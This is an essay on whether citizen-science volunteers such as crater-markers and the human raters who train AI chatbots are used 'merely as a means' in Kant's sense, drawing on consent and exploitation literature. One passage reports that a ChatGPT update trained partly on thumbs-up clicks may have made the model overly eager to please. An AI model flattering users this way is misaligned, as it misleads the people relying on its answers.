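# Citizen-science volunteers and the human raters who train AI models: does the same ethical test apply?

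## Citizen scientists, human raters and using people merely as a means

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or analyse data, usually without pay. Volunteers count birds, measure the brightness of stars and mark features in photographs of other worlds, and professional scientists turn the results into catalogues and papers. Companies that build AI chatbots rely on outsiders in a similar way. Human raters (also called annotators, labellers or data workers) judge what a model produces, and the company uses their judgements to train the model further.

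Some critics hold that certain citizen-science projects use their volunteers merely as a means. The phrase comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who distinguished this wrongful way of using a person from the ordinary ways people use one another every day. Raters resemble volunteers in some ways but not in others, so it is unclear whether the charge applies to them too.

### Marking craters on the Moon

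Planetary scientists estimate the age of a surface by counting its craters, because a surface collects more of them the longer it lies exposed. The Moon has so many small craters that counting them is slow. CosmoQuest, an online research platform founded in 2012, created the Moon Mappers project to give part of the work to the public. Richardson, Plazas Malagón and colleagues (2021) describe the task in *The CosmoQuest Moon Mappers Community Science Project*. A volunteer logs in, completes a tutorial and sees a square piece of a photograph taken by a spacecraft in lunar orbit. The square is 450 pixels, or roughly 225 metres, on a side. The volunteer draws a circle around the rim of each crater. The software discards any circle less than 18 pixels across, which keeps the workload light and limits it to craters that a beginner can make out.

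Fifteen volunteers circle the craters in each square, and a program groups circles that are close together and similar in size. A crater enters the catalogue only if its group contains at least nine circles. At random intervals, the site shows volunteers a square that an expert has already marked and tells them how well their circles match the expert's. The program uses these scores to weight each person's marks. In the project's first year, volunteers made more than 1.1 million identifications, which the program condensed into a catalogue of tens of thousands of craters. *The Moon Zoo citizen science project* (2016) explains that Moon Zoo, an earlier project, also broke a large job into small independent observations, and scientists recombined the results.

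Definitions of citizen science vary in strictness. Reiheld and Gay (2019), in *Coercion, Consent, and Participation in Citizen Science*, use a fairly strict one, on which a project counts only if public participation enables it to produce new knowledge. A school experiment with a known outcome may teach children a good deal about science, but on this definition it is "participatory science" instead. Reiheld and Gay sort what volunteers give into facilities (a backyard weather station, spare computer time), observing time and analysis. Crater marking is analysis, and so is most of what raters do, in the broad sense of judging material that somebody else supplies.

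### Choosing between two answers

In February 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about a fish who "met each day with love and grace". The other wrote looser verse about a fish with a three-second memory, for whom every lap of the bowl is new. Lambert (2025) prints the poems side by side in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training such systems, and asks which is better. Some raters answer such questions for hours, others only once in passing. Each answer is a preference judgement, a statement that one model output is better than another.

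Some rating interfaces offer five positions, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle; others offer eight and no tie, which forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a win for one side before they train on it. Paid raters also work from written instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and awkward cases. They always judge an answer relative to the other one on the screen. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that both answers may be wrong, and that the rater's choice of the less bad one is still useful to the developer.

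A company cannot have a person read every answer that a chatbot produces during training, so it uses the preference judgements to train a second model, the reward model. This model learns to give higher scores to answers that people are more likely to prefer. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the kind that score well. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the reward model reduces the amount of expensive human input, and asking people to compare two outputs avoids the inconsistency that arises when they assign scores. The whole method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

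AI models now supply many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent. He finds that human data is still used, and that companies often regard it as a major advantage over their competitors, so the people who supply it are producing something buyers value highly.

### Who the raters are

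The word "rater" covers people in very different positions. The most obvious are crowdworkers and contractors, who are paid by the hour or by the task to judge outputs. They seldom work directly for the company whose model they judge. In the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. According to Lambert, a developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on instructions, and receives judgements in weekly batches. A contract of about half a million dollars over six weeks is one of the smaller ones.

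Some work needs raters with training in a field. For example, a person who cannot follow a proof cannot judge which of two proofs is better. Lambert reports that demand for mathematics and coding is so high that buyers have to reserve time weeks ahead. Because their knowledge is scarce, these specialists presumably have more bargaining power than crowdworkers who can be replaced quickly.

Some people rate models without pay. Visitors to the public comparison site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The votes feed a leaderboard, and Arena has built a business around it. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling model testing to companies.

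The least deliberate kind of rating is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button that chatbots commonly show under each answer. These clicks can become training data. OpenAI has said that its ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 included a new reward signal built from them, and that this was one of several changes that may together have made the model too eager to please. Anthropic tells users that it may train on chats they have rated in this way. Someone who clicks because an answer helped with a tax form may not think of it as rating, but the developer can still use the click as a judgement of the model's output. By Lambert's account, though, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, so the central case is the paid rater rather than the casual clicker.

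### Kant's formula

Kant stated his supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative, in several ways. One of them, the formula of humanity, is that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Treating a person as an end means, roughly, treating them as having value that does not depend on their usefulness.

The word "merely" matters because using people is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives everyday examples. Customers use waiters to get a meal, and waiters use customers to get tips. Students use professors to gain expertise, and professors use students to try out ideas. None of them need be doing anything wrong. Reiheld and Gay make the same point about research, where even the most willing participant in a medical trial is a means to a treatment that may only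 help somebody else. Every citizen-science project uses people, so that fact alone doesn't make a project wrong.

Using someone also involves more than benefiting from them. A runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing does not use the stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an account by the philosopher Samuel Kerstein, on which an agent uses another person when the agent intentionally does something to or with that person for some purpose and intends the person's presence or participation to help achieve it. Moon Mappers plainly uses its volunteers in this neutral sense, and so does a developer that commissions comparisons use its raters. It is less clear whether a developer uses the people who give a thumbs-up. The encyclopedia leaves open whether using information derived from a person, such as their social media activity, counts as using the person.

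Philosophers disagree about when using a person becomes using them merely as a means. The main proposals depend on whether the person could share the user's purpose or agree to the use. Kant thought that using people merely as a means was always wrong, however much good it did for others. He also thought an act could avoid this and still be wrong, since we can wrong people without using them at all, for instance by showing them contempt. A project or a company could therefore pass Kant's test and still treat people badly in some other way.

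### From volunteers to raters

Alison Reiheld is a philosopher and Pamela Gay an astronomer. Gay also co-wrote the Moon Mappers study by Richardson and colleagues, so she knows this kind of project first-hand. Reiheld and Gay worry that scientists, whose first aim is to get the information they need, may reduce volunteers to tools. They also worry that the records projects keep about volunteers, such as their age and behaviour on the site, can reduce them to data points. They think projects can avoid these dangers, and much of their paper is about how to design one that does.

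Their subject is astronomy, so applying the charge to AI training is an inference from their argument. It rests on a real similarity between the volunteer and the rater. Each makes small judgements on material that someone else has chosen. Someone else then combines these with thousands of others and owns or publishes the result, which is worth far more than any single contribution. If that arrangement can reduce a volunteer to a tool, it is fair to ask why it would not do the same to a rater. Likewise, anyone who finds nothing wrong with the raters' position should explain what, if anything, is wrong with the volunteers'.

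Three differences might explain this, and the most obvious is pay. A contractor who compares poems earns wages, while a person who circles craters gets whatever interest or satisfaction the work provides. But pay does not neatly separate the two groups. Arena's voters and ChatGPT users who rate its answers earn nothing, and some "volunteers" have outside reasons to take part: Reiheld and Gay discuss pupils whose teachers make citizen science compulsory coursework, and people who must complete a quota of volunteer hours.

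Commercial purpose is another possible moral difference. Moon Mappers produces knowledge about the Moon that anyone may read, while a reward model helps a company sell a product. Volunteers do seem to care about this. When a project called Uwingu launched, CosmoQuest received letters from people who feared that someone would sell the naming rights to craters they had mapped, and who were ready to sue to prevent it. But researchers who publish from volunteers' data may also gain privately, through prestige and promotion, and a 2017 American law that encourages federal agencies to use citizen science lists cost-effectiveness among its benefits. It would take an argument to show that a company's profit is morally different from a scientist's career advancement.

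The remaining difference is in the kind of judgement each person makes. Whether a crater is on the Moon doesn't depend on what the volunteer thinks. No similar fact seems to make one goldfish poem better than the other, so the rater may be reporting partly on their own taste. That would make the rater more like the subject of a study than an assistant in one.

The contrast between fact and preference is less sharp in practice. In *The variability of crater identification among expert and community crater analysts*, Robbins, Antonenko and colleagues (2014) asked eight professionals, each with at least six years' experience, to mark craters in the same images, and their counts differed by up to about 45 per cent. Richardson and colleagues report that, in an early analysis of the Moon Mappers data, volunteers identified about a quarter as many craters in the same region when the Sun was high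 as when it was low and the shadows were long. Raters often compare answers to mathematics or programming questions that have a correct answer, and there they are checking facts much as the crater-markers are. The difference between fact and preference may well matter to the ethical question, but it would divide some raters from others as well as raters from volunteers.

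## The charge that citizen science treats volunteers as data sources

Doctors and social scientists usually study other people. In citizen science, members of the public are supposed to help the researcher find something out. To say that a project treats its volunteers as data sources is to accuse it of using them as research subjects instead.

### Participants and research subjects

The European Citizen Science Association (ECSA), a professional body for the field, has tried to distinguish citizen science from traditional research on people. In its Characteristics of Citizen Science, a short guide for funders, policymakers and others who have to decide what counts, ECSA (2020) calls the difference "subtle" and says that anyone who wants to call a health study or a survey citizen science should state which of its features justify the name. In the longer notes that accompany the guide, ECSA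 (2020) explains its worry that researchers in medicine and the social sciences have traditionally seen a member of the public as a "data source" or "informant", someone from whom they extract information and who takes no active part in the project.

A person's actions alone may not show whether they are a participant or a subject. ECSA gives the example of someone who answers an alert on their phone and fills in a few details. They could be doing this for a clinical study or for a highly participatory project, and the only difference may be what the organisers intend and how they frame the work. One person can also be both. A resident who gathers health information in her neighbourhood and helps to analyse it is a participant, but if her own answers are in the data set, she is also a subject.

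To guard against organisers turning subjects into participants through framing alone, ECSA puts the burden of proof on the organisers, who should be able to point to recognised good practice. Contributors must also know that they are taking part, and intend to. ECSA considers telling people that they are contributing to research especially important when they do only small tasks that need little engagement.

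Applied to AI, that condition would exclude a ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up without thinking of it as a contribution to anything. A paid rater would usually meet the condition, but ECSA would still mostly exclude paid raters because it regards crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk as places of work and income. Excluding crowdworkers from the definition of citizen science doesn't make them data sources. ECSA's notes compare people who receive substantial pay for doing research under instruction to research assistants, who clearly help carry out the research.

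### Fifty short cases

ECSA's guide grew out of a survey that Haklay, Fraisl and colleagues (2021) describe in *Contours of citizen science*. They wrote 50 vignettes, cases of 70 to 100 words with fictional characters, and asked people to rate each one from 0 (not citizen science) to 100 (citizen science). To build the cases, they listed ten factors that might matter, such as payment, training and who leads the project, and divided these into 61 finer ones. Five vignettes described activities that are clearly citizen science according to the literature, five described activities that clearly are not, and the other 40 mixed disputed and undisputed features.

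The survey ran for just over two weeks in December 2019, and 333 people gave 5,155 ratings, between 90 and 115 for each vignette. The researchers recruited through social media and through mailing lists in citizen science and neighbouring fields, and most respondents were insiders. About half described their role as academic research, and around 11 per cent answered as private citizens. The ratings therefore reflect how organisers and researchers use the term more than how volunteers see their own position.

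Respondents disagreed about commercial projects. In one vignette, Erik, a teacher in Uppsala, runs a weather station and shares his readings with a company, as do more than 250,000 other people. The company gives him technical support and free forecasts, and uses the data to produce a global forecast that it sells. The average rating was 54, though about a quarter of respondents gave the project 100. More respondents called this case difficult than any other. Many objected that the data were not open, and one wrote that the project would have scored 100 if the data had been public and for research.

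ECSA's guide reflects this split. ECSA advises that an activity aimed mainly at direct commercial benefit is generally not citizen science, but that a company can run a citizen-science project if it is transparent and follows the field's good practice. Under that advice, gathering preference judgements to improve a company's product would generally not count as citizen science, however well the company treated its raters.

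Respondents also disagreed about how much thinking a participant must do. The vignette based on Galaxy Zoo, one of the field's best-known projects, in which volunteers classify images of galaxies online, averaged 80. Some people marked it down because the volunteer takes part in only one stage of the research and gets too little acknowledgement. One respondent wrote that if this counted as citizen science, so should Google's CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. The comparison is harsh, because Galaxy Zoo's volunteers choose the task and can find out what it is for, but it shows that a person can exercise judgement for a project without having any real part in it.

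In another vignette, Jacques pays a subscription to play a space-trading game. In one area of the game, he classifies human proteins and earns credits that he can spend elsewhere. The ratings covered the whole scale. Although the task clearly requires him to think, many commenters doubted that he was taking part in science, because he might not realise that he was. One described the arrangement as a trick to get skilled work cheaply.

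ECSA favoured active engagement that requires the participant's attention, preferably at several stages of the research, but did not insist on it. Volunteers who only lend a project their spare computing power may still count as citizen scientists, for instance if the results depend on their informed decision to contribute.

The researchers wrote one vignette, about a clinical trial, as a clear example of what isn't citizen science, yet 17 per cent of those who rated it gave it a score of 100. A bus driver with arthritis uses an app to report his symptoms several times a day while hospital researchers test a physiotherapy technique. Commenters who considered this citizen science pointed out that he collects the data himself and gets free access to the results, but most commenters saw him as the object of the study.

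In *Delineating the contours of citizen science* (2025, revised January 2026), Fraisl, Haklay and colleagues turned these ratings into guidance by taking 50 per cent agreement as the dividing line and using the respondents' comments to write the explanations. That is a sensible way to find out how a community uses a term, but it cannot show that a project on the wrong side of the line mistreats anybody. The bus driver is a research subject, but if he understands the trial and has freely joined it, the researchers have not mistreated him, so a critic needs a further argument to make "data source" a moral charge.

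### Austria's rule about opinions

Austria has a firmer rule. Since 2018, organisers have had to meet a set of criteria to list their projects on Österreich forscht ("Austria researches"), a national online platform for citizen science. The version in *Quality Criteria for Citizen Science Projects on Österreich forscht* (Heigl, Dörler and colleagues, 2018) excludes projects in which professional scientists "merely" interview people about their opinions, attitudes or way of life, or merely collect data on the participants.

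In its new version of the criteria, Österreich forscht (2025) mainly changed the parts on ethics. *Additional Info*, guidance on that version from the Viennese university BOKU, explains how to read the word "merely". Organisers may run an opinion poll as long as participants also contribute in some other way. If a project gathers only data about its participants, BOKU classes them as "research objects", and the project does not qualify.

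The rule resembles Kant's formula, which also depends on the word "merely", but the two can give different results. The Austrian criteria would exclude from the platform a project in which people only answer an interviewer's questions, even if they do so willingly and with full knowledge of the purpose. Nobody in that project has obviously done wrong by Kant's standard.

Taken literally, the Austrian rule would also exclude raters who only report which poem they like, but not those who check whether a program works. Heigl and colleagues wrote the rule for scientific projects, so applying it to raters is only an analogy, but the rule shows that people can distinguish opinion from analysis and use that distinction to make practical decisions.

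It is hard to tell how often the platform has had to enforce the rule. Dörler, Kieslinger and colleagues (2026), in *Five years of quality criteria for citizen science projects in Austria*, examined 103 applications from 2018 to 2023. The platform eventually listed 97 projects, and the organisers of the other six stopped replying to its questions. It rejected nobody for failing the criteria, though researchers with a plain opinion survey may never have applied. Every application needed some clarification, and organisers could revise their plans during the process, so the criteria seem to work mainly by making organisers explain their projects. The criterion that drew the most comments (83) requires a clear account of who does what in the project. Most organisers had forgotten to describe either the researchers' or the volunteers' role, or to state where volunteers could read about it.

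### Reiheld and Gay's argument

Reiheld and Gay make the moral part of the charge. They start from the premise that, at the most basic level, citizen science exists to benefit scientists, who have work they need done. Volunteers like to help and hope to discover something. Reiheld and Gay fear that this combination creates what they call a Tom Sawyer situation. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom has to paint a fence as a punishment and gets his friends to do it by pretending that painting is a privilege.

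Reiheld and Gay think Tom's fault is deceit. He hides that he will benefit from the work and suffer if nobody does it. If he had asked his friends for a favour and told them why he needed it, their pleasure in helping would have been honest. Reiheld and Gay then imagine a researcher who could map galaxies without help but doesn't want to, and who tells the public that taking part in discovery is a privilege. They ask whether the volunteers will feel tricked when they see the researcher collect publications and prestige.

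The comparison suits some projects better than others. By Reiheld and Gay's own definition, citizen science yields knowledge that scientists could not have produced without the public, whereas Tom could have painted the fence by himself. A scientist with a million craters to study has a better reason to ask for help than Tom had, though she can still mislead people about who gains from it.

Reiheld and Gay distinguish having knowledge from producing it. A pupil who repeats a textbook experiment becomes what philosophers call a knower, and so may a volunteer. But a volunteer whose marks go into a crater catalogue is also a "knowledge producer", because she helps to make knowledge that other people can acquire. Reiheld and Gay think this affects who deserves credit and how a project may use the data. A scientist who publishes the catalogue without acknowledging her fails to credit someone who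 helped make it.

Reiheld and Gay's remark about data points comes from another part of their argument, about the records that projects keep on volunteers, not the data on craters or galaxies. Funders want evidence that a project reaches particular audiences, and researchers study who takes part and how the site's design affects their behaviour. When researchers turn from studying nature to studying the volunteers, the two write, they risk reducing people to "not even tools, but to data points". Reiheld and Gay don't explain why this is worse than being a tool, but presumably it is because a tool at least does some of the project's work, while a data point is only studied.

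The most striking phrase in Reiheld and Gay's paper is a complaint about consent. Volunteers often don't know that anyone is studying them. According to Reiheld and Gay, consent procedures at best tell people about the science and too often omit the research on the volunteers themselves. Reiheld and Gay do not object to the purpose of that research. Organisers who know who takes part can notice whom they have left out, and fairness may require them to find out.

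Reiheld and Gay take their standard for consent from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who hold that a person must authorise something intentionally, with substantial understanding and without coercion. They want volunteers to consent twice, once to the use of their scientific contributions and once to the use of their personal information. They want every project to require a login, because registration lets the organisers explain the project and ask for agreement. They call it unethical to accept contributions from people who have not logged in, and say that some projects connected with Zooniverse, a large citizen-science platform, seem to do this. They know that a login will drive some people away and that many who stay will not read the terms. They propose explaining the essentials in pictures, with a little plain English for those who want it.

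Requiring a login is open to objection because a login shows only that a person ticked a box, not that they understood anything. It also gives the organisers a record of each individual, which makes it easier to study volunteers in the way Reiheld and Gay find troubling. A site that lets visitors classify galaxies anonymously has less personal information to ask permission for. The case for explaining the work before people begin is much stronger than the case for making them register.

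Understanding is also not enough when a person can't reasonably refuse. Reiheld and Gay discuss compulsory coursework and volunteer hours, then describe a harder case from CosmoQuest, the platform that hosts Moon Mappers. Many people with social-emotional disabilities have found safe and supportive company there. If they must share their data to belong, refusing could mean losing a community that they might not find elsewhere. Reiheld and Gay would let them trade some autonomy for companionship in the short run, and want projects to offer ways to join in without doing citizen science. They admit that only wider social change would properly resolve this dilemma.

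The final part of Reiheld and Gay's argument concerns exploitation. In ordinary language, they write, to exploit people is to use them "without benefit or permission for the gain of others". For a more exact definition, they turn to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who saw exploitation as a form of oppression in which the results of one social group's labour pass steadily to another. Social rules about what counts as work, and how to reward it, keep this arrangement in place. Reiheld and Gay cast volunteers as the group that does the labour and professional scientists as the group that receives its results.

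They attribute this transfer to how American science is funded. Funding for junior posts is shrinking, while the law encourages agencies to use citizen science to cut costs. As a result, volunteers now do work that students and junior researchers used to do. Those juniors accepted low pay because the job led to a career, but volunteers get neither pay nor a career.

Young's account does not fit people who mark craters in the evening very well. She wrote about injustice that people suffer because they belong to a particular group, usually one with less power than another. A retired engineer who volunteers for CosmoQuest can stop whenever he likes and is no worse off. Reiheld and Gay themselves note that groups do not always oppress each other. Their point about junior posts may be the stronger complaint, but it mainly concerns would-be scientists, who have lost a way into the profession, rather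 than the volunteers who replaced them.

Reiheld and Gay conclude that scientists must not treat volunteers merely as a means to an end, that consent must be informed and voluntary, and that volunteers must receive credit and understand how others, especially the scientists, will benefit from their work. They add that quite possibly no citizen-science project is ethically ideal.

### What happened when CosmoQuest cut its text

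Reiheld and Gay's main evidence comes from CosmoQuest. In 2016 an outside consultant on website usability told the project's team to remove most of the site's text, because visitors who face a lot of words are less likely to click through to the task. The team had misgivings but had to follow all of the consultant's recommendations because of its funding.

During design tests in 2017 and 2018, the team asked people trying out projects to map the Moon, Mars or Mercury what they thought the site was for. None of them knew, though the tutorial had taught them to do the task accurately. After the redesign, most of the existing users left. New visitors tried the projects more often but didn't stay, and overall participation fell significantly. In 2019 CosmoQuest launched Bennu Mappers, a project to map the asteroid Bennu, and restored much of the text, including explanations of how scientists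 would use the data and how volunteers would get credit. People then took part for longer.

The evidence that volunteers stay when organisers tell them what they are doing is only a correlation, and Reiheld and Gay are careful to write that the change "correlated with" longer participation. The text returned with a new project about a new place, and a NASA spacecraft was exploring Bennu at the time, which may have attracted keener volunteers. Reiheld and Gay give no figures for how many people left or how much longer the later ones stayed, and they had no comparison group. An experiment would have randomly assigned visitors to a wordy or a sparse version of the same project over the same period. The earlier exodus is weak evidence for a similar reason, since long-standing users may have disliked other things about the redesign.

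The design tests are more useful for the ethical question. They show that someone can do a task well without knowing its purpose, regardless of what made people stay. An organiser therefore can't infer from accurately marked craters that a volunteer has understood the project, let alone agreed to it. Similarly, a developer couldn't tell from a rater's good score against gold-standard labels, which are answers the designers fixed in advance, whether the rater knows what the judgements are for.

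### Missing consent and missing benefit

Others share Reiheld and Gay's worry about exploitation, though people in the field disagree about how much it matters. In *A best-worst scaling experiment to prioritize concern about ethical issues in citizen science*, Guerrini, Crossnohere and colleagues (2021) recruited respondents through the Citizen Science Association in the United States. They showed each person a series of small sets drawn from 11 ethical issues and asked which issue in each set was the most concerning and which was the least. This method forces people to rank worries they might otherwise all call serious.

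The answers fell into two patterns. Respondents in a class called "Power to the People" worried most about the imbalance of power between project leaders and participants, the exploitation of participants and the lack of diversity among them. Those in the "Show Me the Data" class worried most about poor data and projects that don't share their results. The study measured concern, not how often projects exploit volunteers, but its results suggest that exploitation is a leading worry for only part of the field.

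It also leaves open what respondents meant by the word. Reiheld and Gay's plain definition covers two complaints, that scientists use people without their permission or that they use them without benefiting them. Either can occur alone, since one organiser might explain everything candidly but offer volunteers nothing except the chance to help, while another might run excellent astronomy lessons but conceal that a company had bought the data.

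The complaint about permission is easily linked to the idea of using someone merely as a means. A volunteer who doesn't know what her work is for, or that somebody is studying her, has had no chance to decide whether she wants to take part. Philosophers disagree about exactly what consent requires, but few would say she has given it.

The complaint about benefit is harder to defend. Reiheld and Gay claim that a project risks using volunteers merely as a means if it offers nothing "beyond the knowledge that they contributed". In the same paper, though, they consider projects that teach nothing but leave room for learning. People can count birds for the Great Backyard Bird Count without understanding the science behind it, although some become curious and go on to learn. Reiheld and Gay concede that leaving this room may be enough to avoid treating people merely as a means.

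In their view, a project that leaves volunteers room to learn passes the Kantian test, but if it isn't designed to inspire learning, it can still fail a utilitarian one. The utilitarian principle is that we should do whatever brings the most happiness and the least suffering to everyone affected, and organisers who could inspire learning by design, and don't, have not done the best they could. That may be a fair criticism, but it concerns missed opportunities, and many well-meaning people are open to it. Since almost any project leaves a curious volunteer room to learn, most of citizen science escapes the Kantian version of the complaint.

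The story of Tom Sawyer supports the same conclusion. If Tom had been honest, he would have offered his friends only the satisfaction of helping him, and Reiheld and Gay see nothing wrong with that.

Volunteers' motives also weaken the complaint. Reiheld and Gay draw on earlier research, including a 2010 study of Galaxy Zoo volunteers that Gay co-wrote, and report that people mainly want to help science or make discoveries. A volunteer who wants to help gets what she came for when she knows she has contributed, so it seems odd to say that she got nothing. The third of the European association's ten principles, which Fraisl and colleagues reproduce, requires that volunteers benefit, and it lists personal enjoyment and the satisfaction of contributing to scientific evidence as benefits. The Austrian criteria also require some added value for volunteers, and BOKU asks organisers to describe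 it in concrete and specific terms.

Reiheld and Gay anticipate the reply that doing science is its own reward, and they point out that the people who say this are the ones asking for the data. That is a good reason for suspicion. Studies of volunteers' motives have a related weakness, because they tend to include mainly people who liked a project enough to stay. But this suspicion does not justify overruling volunteers who understand the arrangement and are happy with it.

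The hope of making a discovery is different from the wish to help. Most people who circle craters will never make a discovery of their own. If organisers use that hope to recruit them and don't mention how rarely it comes true, they are behaving rather like Tom. But then the organisers are at fault for what they led people to believe, so the complaint is now about consent rather than benefit.

Much the same is true of credit. Reiheld and Gay recommend telling volunteers at the start that their names will appear in a long list on a website and that press reports will most likely name only the scientists. They expect that volunteers who know this will not feel wronged later. On this view, a project can offer modest credit if it is honest with volunteers about how little they will get.

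If that is right, consent is the part of the charge most worth testing on raters. Paid raters, unlike volunteers, benefit by earning money from the work. But being paid doesn't mean they know what their preference judgements are for, or who will gain from the model trained on them.

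## What it means to use someone merely as a means

Most modern accounts of Kant's phrase start from one example. A man who needs money asks for a loan and promises to repay it, knowing he won't. Kant writes that the borrower wants to use the lender merely as a means, because the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this conduct or share its end, or purpose. Kant explained the phrase little further, so philosophers have built their own tests from the example. Some tests concern sharing the end and others concern agreement, while several philosophers think neither is the deciding factor.

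An invented project makes the tests easier to compare. The organisers of a website ask volunteers to identify seabirds in aerial photographs. They truthfully say that scientists will use the results to study bird numbers along the coast. They don't say that a company will also sell the results to firms that plan offshore wind farms, although they arranged this before the project began. If they had mentioned it, one in ten volunteers would have left and the rest would have carried on.

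### Sharing the user's end

Perhaps the borrower acts wrongly because the lender could not share his end, meaning that the lender could not also try to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a test has to concern the immediate end. The borrower may intend to spend the money on cancer research, which the lender might gladly support, but his immediate end is to get money from the lender that he will never pay back.

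The test is too weak if "could" means only that sharing the end is logically possible. Suppose a man robs a passer-by of $100. By coincidence, she had been planning to give him that amount, but she doesn't recognise him. She shares his end, yet he still seems to use her merely as a means.

On the more practical reading of Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, you cannot share someone's end if their behaviour prevents you from choosing whether to contribute to it. The borrower's lie prevents that choice, but so do some fairly harmless acts. The encyclopedia describes young hikers, lost in the Rocky Mountains, who follow a man who seems to know the way down. They are too embarrassed to ask for help, so they keep out of sight, and he never gets to choose whether to guide them. It seems too harsh to say that they use him merely as a means. Lina Papadaki would therefore count only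 cases in which the person has a right to make the choice, but then we need to know what rights people have before we can apply the test.

Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, considers a third reading, on which you cannot share an end if pursuing it would defeat an end of your own that you are unwilling to give up. A patient determined to attend his daughter's wedding cannot rationally pursue a surgeon's plan to remove his heart. This reading explains well why the surgeon acts wrongly, but it also condemns fair competition. Kerstein's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009) gives the example of a tennis tournament. A player who wants to come first cannot rationally pursue his opponent's victory, so on this reading each player uses the other merely as a means just by trying to win.

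These readings give different results for the seabird project. On Korsgaard's reading, the organisers use every volunteer merely as a means, because their silence about the sale stops anyone from choosing whether to contribute to it. On Papadaki's reading, a critic must first show that volunteers have a right to know about the sale. That is easier to show than in the hiker's case, since the organisers asked for help and gave only part of the reason. On the third reading, most volunteers could share the goal of selling the data, but one who is campaigning against a wind farm near her village could not, because she would be helping to defeat her own campaign.

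### Whether the person could have refused

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian philosopher, takes her test from Kant's remark about agreement. In her view, we use people merely as a means if they cannot consent to the use, and they can consent only if they could have prevented it by refusing. If a repairer lies about what is wrong with your fridge and you approve an expensive repair, you can't refuse the deception because you don't know about it. Refusing a mugger doesn't help either, because he will take your money anyway.

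Because the volunteers have never heard of the sale, they cannot refuse to contribute to it, although they can leave the seabird site at any moment. The organisers therefore fail O'Neill's test, even though most volunteers would have agreed.

The usual counterexample is a jogger who collapses unconscious in a park. She cannot consent to resuscitation, but a passer-by who saves her life does nothing wrong. We could limit the test to cases in which the user has made consent impossible, but it would still condemn some innocent lies. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) imagines that you ask him whether a man called Grey committed a murder. If he tells you the truth, you won't be able to hide what you know, and Grey will kill you too. Parfit thinks he should lie, and that you would consent if asking you didn't make the lie impossible.

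Parfit reads Kant as asking whether people could rationally consent to how they are treated if they knew all the relevant facts. Suppose rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life. They needn't ask your permission to save the stranger, because you would have good enough reason to agree. This works well for rescues, but suppose the only way to stop a runaway train from killing five people is to drop a woman in front of it. Parfit thinks she could rationally agree to die for the five, so the principle permits dropping her even if she doesn't agree. He accepts this implication, but adds that the act may be wrong for another reason.

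The seabird organisers might appeal to the same principle, since most of their volunteers had no strong reason to refuse. But Parfit also says that actual consent often matters, so even he would not let the organisers rely on hypothetical agreement alone. Pauline Kleingeld rejects his reading of Kant altogether in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (2020). Kant never excuses a theft or a false promise on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed to it.

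### What the user would have done without consent

Kleingeld's own account requires actual consent, and it has three clauses. You use someone merely as a means if and only if:

1. you use that person as a means to your ends;
2. you do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent;
3. where "consent" means genuine, actual consent to serving your end in this particular way.

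The first clause is meant to deal with the jogger. Kleingeld points out that Kant's German verb means "use", while two influential English translations have "treat", which is broader. In Kleingeld's view, someone who resuscitates the jogger for her own sake treats her but does not use her. That is debatable, since the encyclopedia discusses a definition of use on which a doctor who saves a patient's life uses the patient. Kleingeld's later reply to critics, *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), adds a safer answer. Rescuers may presume that people who collapse want to live, unless there is evidence that they don't.

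*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022) raises a different worry about the word "use". If Kant's whole formula covered only people we use, it would give us no duty to help anyone else. The article suggests that "never merely as a means" concerns the people we use, while the command to treat humanity as an end concerns how we treat people generally. Kleingeld gives a similar reply. A driver who speeds for fun endangers other people without using them, but he still violates Kant's formula because he fails to treat them as ends.

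The third clause sets a high standard for consent. Consent is not genuine if it results from deceit, misinformation, misunderstanding or manipulation, and the person has to know which end she is serving and what that will require of her. Approving of the user's general policy is not enough, since a job applicant may admire an employer's fair terms and still turn the job down. The seabird volunteers agreed to help scientists count birds, but none agreed to help a company sell data. On Kleingeld's account, the organisers therefore use all of them merely as a means, including the nine in ten who wouldn't have minded.

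The second clause is the most distinctive because it concerns the user's reasoning as well as what the other person thinks. Kleingeld gives the example of a genocidal dictator who selects people for dangerous medical experiments. One victim sincerely agrees because he believes the results will help a great many people, but the dictator doesn't care whether anybody agrees and would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses all the others merely as a means but not him, when she treats them all alike and for the same reason. Kleingeld then changes the example so that she chooses only victims who consent, because this amuses her. She still uses them merely as a means, since she would choose the ones who protest most loudly if she felt like it.

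This rests on a view of freedom that Kleingeld finds in Kant, on which nobody should be at another person's mercy. A slave whose master lets him rest in the heat of the day gets what he wants, but only because the master happens to allow it. Similarly, my consent protects me only if my refusal would have stopped you. Suppose a newspaper reveals the seabird sale before the project opens, and every volunteer reads the article and is happy to take part. The organisers still fail Kleingeld's test if they would have gone ahead without anyone's agreement.

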